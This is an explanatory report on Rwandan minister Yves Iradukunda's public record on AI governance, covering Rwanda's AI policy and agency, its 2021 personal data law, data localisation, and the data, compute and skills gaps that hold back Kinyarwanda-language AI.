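# Yves Iradukunda on African AI governance, data sovereignty and inclusion

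## Yves Iradukunda's office and his public record on AI

Yves Iradukunda joined Rwanda's Ministry of ICT (information and communication technology) and Innovation as permanent secretary in 2020 and became its first minister of state in September 2025. The ministry is responsible for Rwanda's policy on artificial intelligence, and he has represented it on AI governance before Rwandan senators, on television and at international conferences. AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and international agreements that steer how people build and use AI.

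Most of the AI systems that people in African countries use come from foreign companies, which trained them largely on foreign text and run them in foreign data centres. Much of the African debate on AI governance is about changing this. It covers data sovereignty (a country's power to decide how anyone stores, uses and shares data about its people and institutions), AI that works in African languages, the skills to build it, and compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs. Politicians often add "inclusion", which can mean that people are able to use AI, such as a farmer who can question a chatbot in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, or that states have a say in international AI rules.

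Iradukunda has commented on several of these themes, mostly briefly and nearly always in an official capacity. How much one can read into his comments therefore depends a good deal on the office he held at the time.

### Two posts in one ministry

Before joining the government, Iradukunda advised young scholars on careers at Bridge2Rwanda, then was a senior director at the architecture firm MASS Design Group, then ran the Rwanda office of Allan & Gill Gray Philanthropy, according to his official biography in *About The Ministry*, a page of Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation. A conference biography, eLearning Africa's *Yves Iradukunda*, says he became permanent secretary in March 2020 and credits him with work on telecommunications policy and on partnerships to widen connectivity.

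President Paul Kagame moved Iradukunda from permanent secretary to minister of state on 18 September 2025. A permanent secretary is a ministry's most senior administrator, who manages its staff, money and programmes under the minister's direction. A minister of state holds a political office and sits in the Cabinet, but ranks below the full minister. Nobody had been minister of state at this ministry before, according to AllAfrica's *Rwanda: Kagame Names New State Minister* (2025). Eraste Rurangwa, who had been running the data protection office at the National Cyber Security Authority, took over as permanent secretary.

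Paula Ingabire was the full minister both before and after Iradukunda's promotion. A trade report by Njoya (2025), *Rwanda Names Tech Policy Veteran Yves Iradukunda as New Minister of ICT*, wrongly said that he had succeeded her. The ministry's own page lists both of them, with Ingabire as minister, and she was still addressing young people in that role on 21 October 2026, according to AllAfrica's *Rwanda: Use Social Media to Build Skills* (2026). The error matters because it would attribute every ministry decision since September 2025 to Iradukunda. His promotion gave him a seat in the Cabinet and a more public role, while Ingabire kept final authority in the ministry.

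The ministry's page named him as minister of state in June 2026, but whether he still holds the post in December 2026 is unconfirmed. Kagame reshuffled the government on 10 June, but the three new ministers listed in AllAfrica's *Rwanda: Kagame Appoints New Ministers, Ambassadors* (2026) were all appointed to the Ministry of Infrastructure.

### The National AI Policy

The ministry develops and coordinates national technology policy. Its main product in AI is the National AI Policy, which the Cabinet approved in April 2023, three years into Iradukunda's time as permanent secretary. Some press reports call it Africa's first comprehensive AI policy, although Mauritius had published an AI strategy in 2018 and Egypt in 2021. *The National AI Policy* of Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation credits institutions but no individuals. The ministry developed it with RURA, the utilities regulator,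 and had help from the German development agency GIZ, the consultancy The Future Society, and Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR), which works on the governance of new technologies. More than 120 people took part in the consultation. Iradukunda was the ministry's top administrator throughout, so he very likely contributed to the text, but no part of it can be attributed to him.

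The policy sets out to use AI for economic growth and a better quality of life, and to make Rwanda "Africa's AI Lab and Responsible AI Champion". It has six priority areas:

- skills and AI literacy
- infrastructure and compute
- data
- AI in public services
- AI in private business
- ethical guidelines

The policy calls the first three enablers, the next two accelerators and the last a safeguard. It makes fourteen recommendations and includes a plan to implement them over five financial years from 2023/24. According to the policy, start-ups struggle to get compute, there is too little digitised data, and most of the data held by public bodies and companies is inaccessible. The proposed remedies include a corps of teachers trained in AI and a feasibility study for a continental AI hub in Rwanda. The last recommendation is that Rwanda take part in international bodies that write AI principles.

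Skills get the most space in the policy. *Rwanda's AI Ambition Takes Shape as Cabinet Approves New Agency* (Nkurunziza, 2026) quotes Ingabire as saying that 70 per cent of the policy is about them. In the published plan, the skills area has 21 of the 73 numbered activities, or about 29 per cent. Training also appears under other headings, but it is hard to reach 70 per cent by including it, so her figure is probably better read as a statement of emphasis.

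The policy is not a law, so it creates no offences and gives nobody a right to complain. RURA's ethical guidelines are its only safeguard, and the plan measures their success by counting the companies and government institutions that use them. Binding duties come mainly from the 2021 law on personal data.

It is harder to say how far Rwanda has carried out the plan. *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026), from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), praises the country's connectivity, data rules and young institutions. But UNDP is a partner of the ministry, and the two run a start-up competition together, so it is not entirely impartial. The minister herself has provided more useful evidence.

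### The National AI Agency

On 8 June 2026 the Cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency. Ingabire explained the decision in The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency*. She claimed that Rwanda was among Africa's leaders in AI readiness, but added that "readiness is not the same as delivery". She said AI work was spread across several institutions, and none had a single mandate to drive it at national scale.

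That admission is significant because the 2023 policy had proposed a body with nearly the same mandate. A Responsible AI Office inside the ministry was to open within the first year, coordinate the other institutions and monitor the whole plan. According to the trade site iAfrica, the new agency takes over the work of an AI office within the ministry, so an office of this kind did exist. If Ingabire's description is right, it never had the authority to coordinate the other institutions.

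The agency's mandate covers AI in government, research, skills, ethics and safety, industry, commercialisation and international engagement. Ingabire named five problems it should tackle: slow implementation and shortages of AI-ready data, computing infrastructure, talent and investment. It will build and deploy AI but will not replace C4IR, which she described as a platform for policy and regulatory experiments. AllAfrica's *Rwanda: Govt to Set Up National Artificial Intelligence Agency* (2026) reports that the Cabinet's aim was to "accelerate" AI development, innovation, adoption, investment and governance. The agency must therefore both promote AI and ensure that it is safe, and these two jobs can conflict.

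Kagame appointed three of the agency's senior officials on 27 October 2026. AllAfrica's *Rwanda: National AI Agency Gets New Leaders* (2026) names them as Olivier Twagirayezu for operations, Jessica Ingabire for delivery and Robert Kayinamura for strategy and partnerships. Twagirayezu had directed the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, a programme that develops AI tools for health, education and farming. C4IR hosts the hub, and the Gates Foundation helps to fund it. These reports do not mention Iradukunda. The ministry is to oversee the agency's creation, but his role in that is unclear.

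### His known statements on AI

Six statements make up the known record.

- 2 April 2025, television interview: on the eve of the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, he discussed the policies, talent and infrastructure that AI requires, in CNBC Africa's *Rwanda set to host global AI summit* (2025).
- April 2025, podcast interview: at the summit itself he talked to the ministry's own programme about Rwanda's place in African AI, in Tech Decoded's *AI, Africa & Ambition*.
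- Edition for April to August 2025, own text: he signed the welcome note in *#TechHubChronicles* (2025), the newsletter of Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, which praises the summit and the national data sharing policy.
- 16 October 2025, press report: he told senators that the AI Scaling Hub would spend part of its budget on local start-ups and expected its first applications to be running in 2026, according to The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda's AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025).
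- November 2025, own text: Iradukunda (2025) is his speech for Rwanda at a United Nations telecommunications conference in Baku, with a passage on AI and Africa's place in it.
- Undated, but after his promotion, press report: he spoke about applied AI and international partnerships at the general assembly of the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, according to iAfrica.

He has certainly said more than this. MWC Kigali's *Yves Iradukunda*, for instance, lists him as a speaker at the mobile industry's October 2025 conference but includes none of his remarks. In his statement on becoming minister of state, he referred to "transformative technology" in general and did not mention AI.

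These sources vary in quality. Only the newsletter note and the Baku speech give his sentences in full, and both are short. The Digital Cooperation Organization report paraphrases him throughout. The text accompanying the CNBC Africa interview is an automatic summary that the broadcaster warns may be inaccurate, so it is decent evidence of the topics he raised but poor evidence of his wording. Even direct quotations may not be exact. Onyeagoro (2025), in *Yves Iradukunda Named Rwanda's Minister of State for ICT and Innovation*, quotes him as promising "a brighter future for Rwandans", while Njoya's version of the same sentence has "a better future".

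The signed note also needs careful reading. In it, Iradukunda writes that leaders at the Kigali summit "committed USD 60 billion" to a "sovereign and inclusive AI ecosystem" for the continent. Nkurunziza more cautiously describes a planned fund that organisers expect to raise up to that amount. Iradukunda may not have chosen the words "sovereign and inclusive" himself, since an unsigned article in the same issue uses the phrase "sovereign and inclusive AI future". The note's last two sentences, about teamwork and keeping up momentum, reappear with one word changed in the ministry's *#TechHubChronicles* (2026), over Rurangwa's signature. The most likely explanation is a shared template or drafter. Iradukunda signed the note and is answerable for it, but it is weak evidence of how he personally thinks about sovereignty.

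### Reading a serving official

Most of this follows from the job. A permanent secretary carries out the government's policy, and a minister of state is expected to defend it. When Iradukunda agrees with the National AI Policy, or quotes Kagame as he did in Baku, he is doing what any holder of his office would do, so these statements are little evidence of his personal views.

Iradukunda's one apparent departure from the official line more likely reflects a change in the government's thinking than a personal emphasis. At the Digital Cooperation Organization, he wanted AI to deliver practical results and not just experiments, whereas the 2023 policy had presented Rwanda as Africa's AI laboratory. Ingabire gave much the same reason for creating the agency.

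This report attributes a view to Iradukunda only where a source attributes it to him. The policy is evidence of what the Cabinet approved, and Ingabire's and Kagame's remarks are evidence of their own views. Views on sovereignty are particularly easy to misattribute. Rurangwa made the call for a "sovereign AI ecosystem built by Africa and for Africa" in the ministry's newsletter for the end of 2025. Njoya lists digital sovereignty among the new minister of state's tasks, but that is a journalist's account of the job.

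The record contains no direct statement from him on African languages in AI, the 2021 data law, data sovereignty (a country's control over its data) or data localisation (a requirement to store or process data inside the country). His phrase about a sovereign AI ecosystem comes closest, but it concerns AI in general. If he has discussed any of these subjects, the Tech Decoded interview is a likely place, since it is advertised as a wide-ranging conversation covering policy, infrastructure, partnerships and local talent.

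## Personal data protection and national control over data

Iradukunda has spoken about data mainly as something to share. In 2025 he twice praised a government policy on how public bodies exchange data, linking it to AI the second time. The 2021 data law sets most of the rules on who may see that data and where it may go, but he has made no known statement about the law. Officials often discuss the law and the policy together as matters of sovereignty, which conflates three separate ideas.

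### Protection, sovereignty and localisation

Data protection means rules that give individuals rights over information about them and put duties on whoever handles it. Data sovereignty concerns a country's power over data, while data localisation concerns only where data is stored or processed. Localisation is one possible means to sovereignty, but a country can have it without much other power over data.

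A country can have data protection without localisation. For example, it might let patients see, correct and delete their hospital records while hospitals store them wherever they like. Another country might order hospitals to keep all records on servers in the capital but give patients no rights over them, which is localisation without data protection. A country that keeps its data on local servers would still have weak sovereignty over it if a foreign company owned and ran the servers and the country could not inspect them or stop the company copying their contents abroad.

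Rwanda's data protection law gives individuals rights, makes storage in Rwanda the default and lets a Rwandan authority decide on exceptions. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Law No. 058/2021 relating to the protection of personal data* classes the storage rule as a data localisation requirement, but notes that a certificate from the authority permits storage abroad.

### What the 2021 law requires

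Rwanda's *Law relating to the protection of personal data and privacy* (2021), published in the Official Gazette, has 70 articles. It took effect on 15 October 2021 and gave existing organisations two years to comply. The law covers anyone who processes personal data in Rwanda, including public bodies. It also covers foreign companies that process data about people in the country. Most duties fall on the "controller", who determines how to process the data, and the "processor", who handles it on the controller's behalf.

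Consent is the first of eight legal grounds for processing personal data. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, the duties of a public entity, the controller's legitimate interests, and authorised research. Sensitive data, which includes health, biometric and criminal records as well as political opinions, can be processed on only five grounds, the first of which is also consent.

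People can ask for a copy of their data and find out where it came from and whether it has gone abroad. They can have it corrected, moved to another organisation or, in many cases, erased. They can also object to its use and, with exceptions such as explicit consent, refuse a decision based solely on automated processing if it would significantly affect them. Anyone dissatisfied with an organisation's response has 30 days to appeal to the supervisory authority, which must answer within 60 days.

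The law defines that authority only as the public body in charge of cyber security. In practice this is the National Cyber Security Authority. It registers controllers and processors, investigates complaints, issues regulations and imposes administrative fines. A company that operates without a certificate or fails to report a breach faces a fine of 1 per cent of its global turnover. The most serious violations are crimes:

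| Offence | Prison term | Fine, in million Rwandan francs |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful access, use, sharing or transfer | 1–3 years | 7–10 |
| Unlawful destruction or alteration | 3–5 years | 7–10 |
| Unlawful sale | 5–7 years | 12–15 |
| Unlawful collection or processing of sensitive data | 7–10 years | 20–25 |

A court can impose the prison term, the fine or both. A convicted company pays 5 per cent of its annual turnover, and the court may close it. Mishandling sensitive data, which hospitals and clinics routinely handle, carries a longer sentence than selling ordinary data.

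### A clinic that sends speech abroad

Suppose a private clinic in Kigali wants to record patients describing their symptoms and send the recordings to an AI model hosted abroad, which returns a written summary for the doctor. The recordings are sensitive personal data because they reveal patients' health. The clinic is the controller, and the AI company is a processor as long as it works only on the clinic's behalf. If the company also used the recordings to train its own models, it would probably become a controller too and need its own legal ground for that use.

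The clinic would have to do roughly the following.

1. Register with the authority, stating what data it will process, why, who will receive it, which country it will go to and what the risks are (Articles 29 and 30). The authority has 30 working days to issue a certificate to an applicant who meets the requirements.
2. Appoint a data protection officer and carry out an impact assessment (Articles 38 and 40). New technologies trigger an assessment, and so does large-scale processing of sensitive data, so the clinic can hardly avoid one.
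3. Choose a legal ground (Articles 10 and 46). Consent is the safest. There is a medical ground, but it refers to preventive and occupational medicine and public health, and it may not stretch to a tool that summarises consultations.
4. Tell patients who will receive the recording, for what purpose and for how long, and that it will leave Rwanda (Article 42). They can consent orally, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. A parent or guardian decides for a child under 16. Because consent must be free, the clinic should still treat a patient who refuses.
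5. Sign a written contract with the AI company that sets out each side's responsibilities (Articles 4 and 49). A company with no base in Rwanda must also name a representative there (Article 39).
6. Establish a basis for the transfer (Article 48) and, if the company will keep the recordings, obtain a certificate that allows storage abroad (Article 50).
7. Secure the recordings, for instance through encryption, log who opens them and destroy them once they have served their purpose (Articles 11, 16 and 52). If there is a breach, the clinic has 48 hours to notify the authority and 72 hours to submit a report.

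The sixth step is the least clear. Article 48 lists conditions for a transfer, including authorisation by the authority, the person's consent and necessity for one of several purposes, but the English text has neither "and" nor "or" between them. According to allAfrica's *Why 2026 Is the Year of Accountability for Data Controllers and Processors*, Articles 48 to 50 require authorisation for every transfer. The wording fits better with a list of alternatives, because one of the purposes is to protect someone who is incapable of consenting, and nobody could use that provision if consent were always required. On this reading, a patient's consent is enough for the transfer itself, though storage abroad still needs the certificate. Given the penalties, a cautious clinic would seek authorisation anyway.

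Under Article 49, several of the grounds for transfer, including authorisation, do not apply to public bodies carrying out their functions. For a public hospital, this could mean either that it needs no authorisation or that it cannot rely on one.

Under the law, a patient who withdraws consent can ask the clinic to erase the recording, and the clinic must pass the request on to others who hold it. But no article covers removing what an AI model has already learned from the recording, which is harder than deleting the file. The clinic's best protection is a contract that forbids the company to train on the recordings.

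It is hard to tell how closely organisations follow these steps. PwC's *Why data protection in Rwanda goes beyond registration* (2026) reports a surge in registrations and warns clients that obtaining the certificate does not complete their obligations. PwC sells compliance advice, so it has a reason to stress the remaining work, but it is right that registration is only the first step.

### The National Data Sharing Policy

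Rwanda launched its National Data Sharing Policy in May 2025. According to Oloyede in *Rwanda charts a new course for government data sharing*, the policy governs the exchange of data, including sensitive data, between government agencies. It is not an open data policy, which would publish government data for anyone to use, Oloyede writes.

An agency that wants another agency's data submits an application form to a new Data Governance Unit. If the unit approves the request, the two agencies sign a legally binding agreement and must exchange the data through a common platform. The ministry provides guidance and oversight, and the 2021 law continues to apply. Oloyede notes that the policy has little detail on penalties, so compliance depends mainly on the unit's supervision and the mandatory platform.

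Iradukunda first argued for the policy in the 2025 newsletter of Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation. He wrote that it was changing how government institutions exchange information and making services "more efficient, responsive, and citizen-centered". According to an unsigned article in the same issue, agencies can check and reuse data they already hold, so citizens face less paperwork and get faster service. The article also mentions an investment of 10 billion Rwandan francs in common standards and safeguards.

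Iradukunda went further in November 2025, in a speech in Baku for the Government of Rwanda (2025) that was mostly about connectivity and international cooperation. He said the policy was enabling innovation "particularly within public institutions but also in the private sector", and was opening possibilities for AI to drive growth and improve public services.

Both statements were premature. The plan runs from 2025 to 2029, and its 2025 milestones were to set up the Data Governance Unit, define data standards and begin the platform project. Agencies could hardly have transformed their services by August with a platform that was still at the project stage. The claim about the private sector also needs explaining, because the policy does not give companies access to government data. Companies might gain indirectly, such as through a contract to build a tool that uses data agencies have combined,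 but Iradukunda gave no example.

### Why protection might help sharing

The official case for having both the law and the policy can be put as three premises and a conclusion.

1. AI that works well in Rwanda needs usable data about Rwanda.
2. People and agencies share data only under rules they trust.
3. Data protection provides such rules.
4. So protection and sharing support each other.

In his Baku speech, Iradukunda linked shared data to AI, which supports part of the first premise. Neither of his statements on the policy mentions privacy rights, so the rest needs another source. The regulator linked privacy rights to data sharing in an April 2022 guide, summarised in DataGuidance's *NCSA publishes guide on key principles for processing personal data*. The guide names two main goals of the law: giving citizens control over their data and enabling trusted data flows at home and abroad.

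Ingabire made a related argument at an AI summit in Delhi on 20 February 2026, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026). She said Rwanda was pursuing data sovereignty "by design" as it built a national data hub, and did not want to wait for a crisis before asking who was using its data. She called the 2021 law the foundation for this.

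The first premise is sound. UNDP lists fragmented data systems among the main constraints on AI in Rwanda, and the government's 2026 strategy for digital public infrastructure (shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange) ties AI capability to high-quality, shareable data, according to GovInsider's *Africa's biggest AI risk isn't being left behind. It's being misread*.

The second premise is too strong. Agencies also share data when ordered to, and citizens often have no choice, since the law lets public bodies process data without consent when their duties require it. A weaker, more convincing version is that an official who could go to prison for misusing health records has good reason to refuse every request for them, and a formal approval procedure gives that official a safe way to agree.

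Even then, protecting data sometimes conflicts with sharing it. Article 37 forbids further processing that is incompatible with the original purpose of collection, yet much of the value of data for AI comes from new uses. The conflict is minor when agencies combine anonymised figures, as in Oloyede's example of matching health data with education statistics to find areas that need help. It is much more serious for the clinic's recordings, because a voice is hard to anonymise.

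### The cost of keeping data at home

Localisation can be expensive for a small country, because a data centre has high fixed costs and there are few users to share them. If every African country required local storage, an AI company would have to run dozens of small sites or, more likely, skip the smaller countries. This argument is sound, although cloud companies such as Microsoft have a commercial interest in it because they can serve many countries from a few large sites.

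Lacina Koné, who heads Smart Africa, an alliance of 41 states, takes the opposite view. In African Business' *Data is the new oil*, he argues that "African data must stay in Africa", because whoever holds the data will capture its value. He also says that only 152 of the world's 8,000 data centres, less than 2 per cent, are in Africa. Koné sees this as a danger and a reason to build more, but it also means that a strict rule to keep data in Africa would have little capacity to rely on today.

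The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Koné is talking about Africa as a whole. He wants African states to harmonise their policies and form one large market. He would be satisfied if a Kigali clinic stored its recordings in Nairobi, but under Article 50 the clinic would need the same certificate as for storage in Virginia. If other countries copied Rwanda's rule, they would split the market that Koné wants to create.

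The government would presumably reply that the rule is conditional. A conditional rule seems defensible for a country of Rwanda's size, but much depends on how the authority applies it. The government's *Rwanda Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023) calls for access to world-class international cloud services at competitive prices and for Rwanda to host its own cloud infrastructure. Both are possible if the authority grants certificates quickly and on clear criteria. If it is slow or unpredictable, the default of local storage will work much like a ban on storing data abroad for a small clinic or start-up.

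### When the state holds the data

National control can also strengthen the state against its own citizens. Rwanda's law protects people better from a careless clinic than from a government agency. Public bodies have two broad grounds of their own for processing data, the public interest and the duties of a public entity. The right to erasure does not apply when processing serves the public interest or official authority. Article 52 allows data to be kept longer to investigate crime, collect taxes or protect national security, and sets no maximum period. The state's cyber security authority supervises data protection, and no article of the law guarantees its independence.

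Rwanda is introducing a single digital ID for which citizens submit facial scans, fingerprints and iris scans, according to the ministry's newsletter. Kagame has described a Health Intelligence Centre that collects real-time data from across the health system and uses AI to predict disease outbreaks. Such systems have obvious benefits, but linking them through a common platform could give officials a far more complete picture of a person than any single agency had before.

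Ingabire acknowledged in Delhi that Rwandans wonder what guardrails apply to their personal data, and she pointed to the 2021 law. The law contains real safeguards against the state. Public bodies must register, log who opens personal data and show the logs to the authority on request. Large-scale monitoring of public places requires an impact assessment. People can take disputes to court and claim compensation for serious damage.

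These safeguards are only a partial answer because they depend on one part of the state checking another. The Data Governance Unit, which approves exchanges between agencies, works under the ministry's oversight. The legal text cannot show whether such checks work in practice. Better evidence would include published rulings against public bodies and figures on how often police and security services obtain data from other agencies. Without such evidence, the claim that the law builds trust is stronger for private companies than for the government.

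### Control without the means to use data

The last objection is that control over data does little for a country that cannot use the data, because it could still have to buy every AI system from abroad. UNDP lists scarce advanced AI talent and high compute costs among Rwanda's constraints.

*Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa* (Ochieng, 2025) quotes Rwanda's President Paul Kagame as saying that Africa must be an active player in AI and not just a market for it, which would take infrastructure and trained people. *A Market, Not a Participant* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Prime Minister Justin Nsengiyumva set three tests for AI sovereignty, meant to show whether a country is taking part in the AI economy or merely serving as a market. By those tests, where a country's data is stored is not enough to establish AI sovereignty.

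Ingabire replies that control over data gives Rwanda something to bargain with. She said in Delhi that Rwanda would not invite a foreign company to train on its data and "just leave us with an application". Rwanda wants partners to train Rwandans and develop systems jointly with them. This could work for data that a company wants and cannot easily get elsewhere, such as recordings of Kinyarwanda speech in clinics, but it is less likely to work for data similar to what larger countries already offer.

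The bargaining also depends on being able to refuse a deal. The authority can prohibit the Kigali clinic from sending its recordings abroad, but the clinic would then need a model that runs in Rwanda and can interpret its patients' speech.

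## Local languages, computing power and skills

A Kigali clinic that cannot send its recordings abroad needs a model that can process spoken Kinyarwanda, a computer to run it and someone to maintain it. Iradukunda has talked about the last two. In April 2025, according to the automatic summary of his CNBC Africa interview, he said Africa needed the right policies, talent and infrastructure for AI to drive growth. He also mentioned work with Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Rwanda to train local staff. Kagina's *Minister Ingabire urges innovators to build AI solutions with values, ethics* reports that Iradukunda's minister, Ingabire, gave a longer list that month: data, skills, compute, regulation and use cases.

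At the fifth general assembly of the Digital Cooperation Organization, Iradukunda said Rwanda aimed to be a regional hub for applied AI with measurable national results, under rules that promote both safety and growth. He added that developing economies would need strong global partnerships to close their gaps in infrastructure and skills.

Together, Iradukunda's remarks imply that AI brings growth only where there are policies, skilled people and infrastructure, that Rwanda has a policy but not enough of the other two, and that foreign partners can supply them sooner than Rwanda could alone. The evidence for the shortages is good, but the claim about partners is weaker, because a partner can make up for a shortage for years without helping the country to end it.

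Iradukunda emphasizes applied AI, so his argument is more modest than much of the talk about sovereignty. A country that wants useful tools needs models that work in its own language, but it does not have to train a large model from scratch.

### Scarce text and speech

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text and adjusting after each error. It needs examples of a word in many contexts to learn how people use it. Common English words appear millions of times in the training text, while a Kinyarwanda idiom may appear only a handful of times.

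Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) report in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* that, excluding English, African languages made up less than 0.5 per cent of more than four billion documents in FineWeb2, a web collection that developers use to train multilingual models. Russian made up 13.3 per cent. GSMA, the mobile industry's association, reports in *MWC25 Kigali* (2025) that fewer than 0.1 per cent of online resources are in African languages and 53 per cent are in English.

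Test scores follow the same pattern. Azime and colleagues compared models on seven tasks in English and 14 African languages, including Kinyarwanda. GPT-4.1 averaged 81 points in English and 67 in the African languages. The gap was about three points for recognising what a user wants, but more than 22 for mathematics. These averages are a poor guide to Kinyarwanda alone, and GPT-4.1 dates from 2025. Current models are much stronger overall, but comparable Kinyarwanda scores for them are hard to find.

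Speech recognisers need their own data because they learn from recordings matched with transcripts. BMZ Digital.Global's *Voice technology infrastructure for artificial intelligence engine in Rwanda’s local language (Kinyarwanda)* reports that, without such data in Kinyarwanda, voice services in Rwanda worked only for people who spoke English or French. UN DESA's *AI Services*, a set of slides from 2024, counts more than 2,200 hours of open Kinyarwanda voice data from over 1,000 speakers and calls this the largest open voice dataset for an African language. The slides also describe Mbaza, a Covid-19 chatbot that had answered more than 14 million questions since July 2021.

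A few years of organised collecting can make speech data much less scarce. The data may still not be enough for clinical use, because people recorded for a dataset may sound very different from sick patients in a noisy room.

### What a Kinyarwanda word costs

Kinyarwanda is also more expensive to process than English. Before a model handles text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The tokenizer keeps strings whole if they were frequent in the text its developers built it from, so common English words tend to stay whole while Kinyarwanda words break into pieces. Providers charge by the token, and a model can take in only a fixed number of tokens at once.

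*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) counted the tokens in sentences that professionals had translated into each language. With GPT-5's tokenizer, English took 1.22 tokens per word and Kinyarwanda 2.29, or 1.88 times as many. A model with room for 128,000 tokens could hold about 105,000 words of English or 56,000 of Kinyarwanda. Somide estimates that a health service answering 200,000 queries a month would pay about $96,000 a year in Kinyarwanda and $51,000 in English.

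These figures probably overstate the penalty. Somide's cost formula treats 1,000 words as the same amount of meaning in any language, but a Kinyarwanda word often contains more than an English one. *Ndagukunda*, for example, means "I love you". Suppose a tokenizer cut it into four tokens and the English phrase into three. Kinyarwanda would then take four times as many tokens per word, but only a third more to express the same thing. A fairer comparison would be:

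cost ratio = (Kinyarwanda tokens per word ÷ English tokens per word) × (Kinyarwanda words ÷ English words in the same text)

If a Kinyarwanda translation needed 800 words for every 1,000 in English, the ratio would be 1.88 × 0.8, or about 1.5. The 800 figure is an assumption, but Somide acknowledges that word counts can distort results for languages with a structure like Kinyarwanda's.

*The Token Tax* (2025) claims that doubling the number of tokens per word quadruples the time and cost of training. Part of a model's work does grow with the square of a text's length, because the model compares every token with every other. But developers normally cut training text into pieces of a fixed length, so the cost rises roughly in line with the number of tokens.

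A tokenizer designed for Kinyarwanda should split words less. Yali Labs, a Kigali company, built one called Alta and released it for anyone to use, according to The New Times. The company's co-founder, Philbert Murwanashyaka, wants Rwandans to build their own models and not just adapt foreign ones. Using Alta more or less requires that, since a model can use only the tokenizer it was trained with. The clinic could not use Alta with GPT-5. Someone would have to train a new model with it or heavily retrain an existing one.

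### Fluent Kinyarwanda, poor understanding

Current models write Kinyarwanda fluently, which makes it easy to overestimate how well they understand it. *KinyaProp* (Niyigaba, Yang and Vosoughi, 2026) tests their understanding with a hard task, spotting propaganda in news articles. According to *Working to Combat Propaganda in Overlooked Languages*, an account from the researchers' university, Dartmouth, the team recruited three native speakers in Rwanda with advanced training in the language and taught them about propaganda techniques for three months. The three then marked up more than 600 Kinyarwanda articles. A passage entered the dataset if at least two of them agreed on it, and the team sorted the passages into 16 categories. The most common technique was the appeal to authority, such as praise for the government or its leader.

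Niyigaba and colleagues report that the models missed much of the propaganda and mostly caught passages with explicit wording. The models' scores were extremely low and unstable for propaganda techniques that depend on how a whole passage works.

Dartmouth gives examples of both misses and false alarms. A politician accused a rival party of "crushing" human rights, using a word that suggests grinding something in a mortar. ChatGPT read it as an ordinary word for violation and treated the sentence as neutral. Models also flagged *kwicwa n'inzara*, a common way to say one is hungry, because it literally means dying of hunger and includes the word for killing.

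Identifying propaganda requires judgement even from trained readers, so poor results here do not mean that a model would fail at summarising a consultation. The hunger example is still worrying for the clinic, because a patient might well use that phrase and a tool that interpreted it literally could record an emergency.

It is less certain that the dataset solves the problem. Dartmouth says models detect misinformation in Kinyarwanda with high accuracy once they have access to the dataset, but the paper's abstract reports no such improvement and concludes that models do not reliably match human annotators. Newer models may do better, with or without the dataset.

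### Building a model in Kigali

Yali Labs spent close to $500,000 trying to train its own model but didn't get the one it wanted, Murwanashyaka told The New Times. He said the model produced nonsense because the company lacked good text to train it on. The company also had no graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) in Rwanda, so it had to work with partners, which raised its costs. He said public institutions seemed willing to share their Kinyarwanda material, but the company never received it.

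Jean Marc Ntirushwa, whose firm developed a Kinyarwanda tool called Incuti AI, described a similar problem in an August 2026 article on AllAfrica. He said institutions often call their paper records confidential and leave his requests on hold. Some of this caution is reasonable, because books are protected by copyright and the 2021 data law includes prison terms. But a blanket refusal treats dictionaries and collections of folk tales as if they were as sensitive as medical files.

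The ministry told The New Times that it was surveying what Kinyarwanda material exists and in what formats, and working with the Rwanda Cultural Heritage Academy, which has digitised part of its collection. It also promised a central platform where start-ups could request public-sector datasets. If the platform opens to start-ups, it will lend some support to Iradukunda's claim in Baku about the private sector.

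A shortage of computing power is harder to fix by administrative effort. Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but less than 1 per cent of its data-centre capacity, according to GSMA. Rwandan universities and start-ups often rent expensive foreign cloud services because there are few local GPUs, according to UNDP's *Assessing Rwanda’s Potential in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Innovation*.

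Rwanda's domestic computing capacity is small. Hanyurwimfura (2026) says in *Advancing science through the development of artificial intelligence* that the University of Rwanda's data science centre has a high-performance computer, while the National Data Centre is still under development. Samuel Mizero, founder of the start-up UMVA AI, runs servers where Rwandans can store data locally. He told AllAfrica that he wanted the new National AI Agency to push for lower electricity costs.

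The agency is supposed to give researchers and start-ups access to shared computing. Esther Kunda, the ministry's director general for innovation, said in the same article that sharing would significantly reduce the cost of entry. Sharing would save money because a start-up that trains models for five weeks a year leaves its machines idle for the other 47, and ten such firms could take turns on the same ones. Kunda gave no size, price or opening date for the shared computing.

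Applied AI needs less computing power than this debate might suggest, because running a model takes far less than training one. Somide points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, run on a customer's own machines. The clinic could pair one of them with a Kinyarwanda speech recogniser and keep every recording in Kigali. This would not reduce the number of tokens, since gpt-oss splits text exactly as GPT-5 does. The clinic would also need someone to install the system, adapt it to medical Kinyarwanda and notice when it went wrong.

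### Two names on a list

Few people can fine-tune a language model for Kinyarwanda, meaning train an existing model further on examples in the language. Carl Mabuka, who helps run a Kigali software company, once listed everyone in the city who could and came up with two names, both booked for the year. In his opinion piece, published on AllAfrica in June 2026, he adds that a good Rwandan engineer can earn about three times the local rate by working remotely for a foreign employer, for example in Berlin.

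Mabuka admits he is not neutral, because his company would gain from a larger pool of talent. His list also covers only one specialised job and the people he knew of. But UNDP and Hanyurwimfura both describe a shortage of advanced specialists, so the shortage is probably real.

Moses Mugisha, president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum, gives a very different assessment in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026). He writes that the National AI Policy's emphasis on skills has already produced a capable workforce, though he offers no figures. His better point is that Rwanda needs trained people to govern AI as well as to build it, because an official who cannot interpret a risk assessment cannot tell whether an AI system meets the rules. Iradukunda wants rules that serve both safety and growth, but without trained officials the safety rules would go mostly unenforced.

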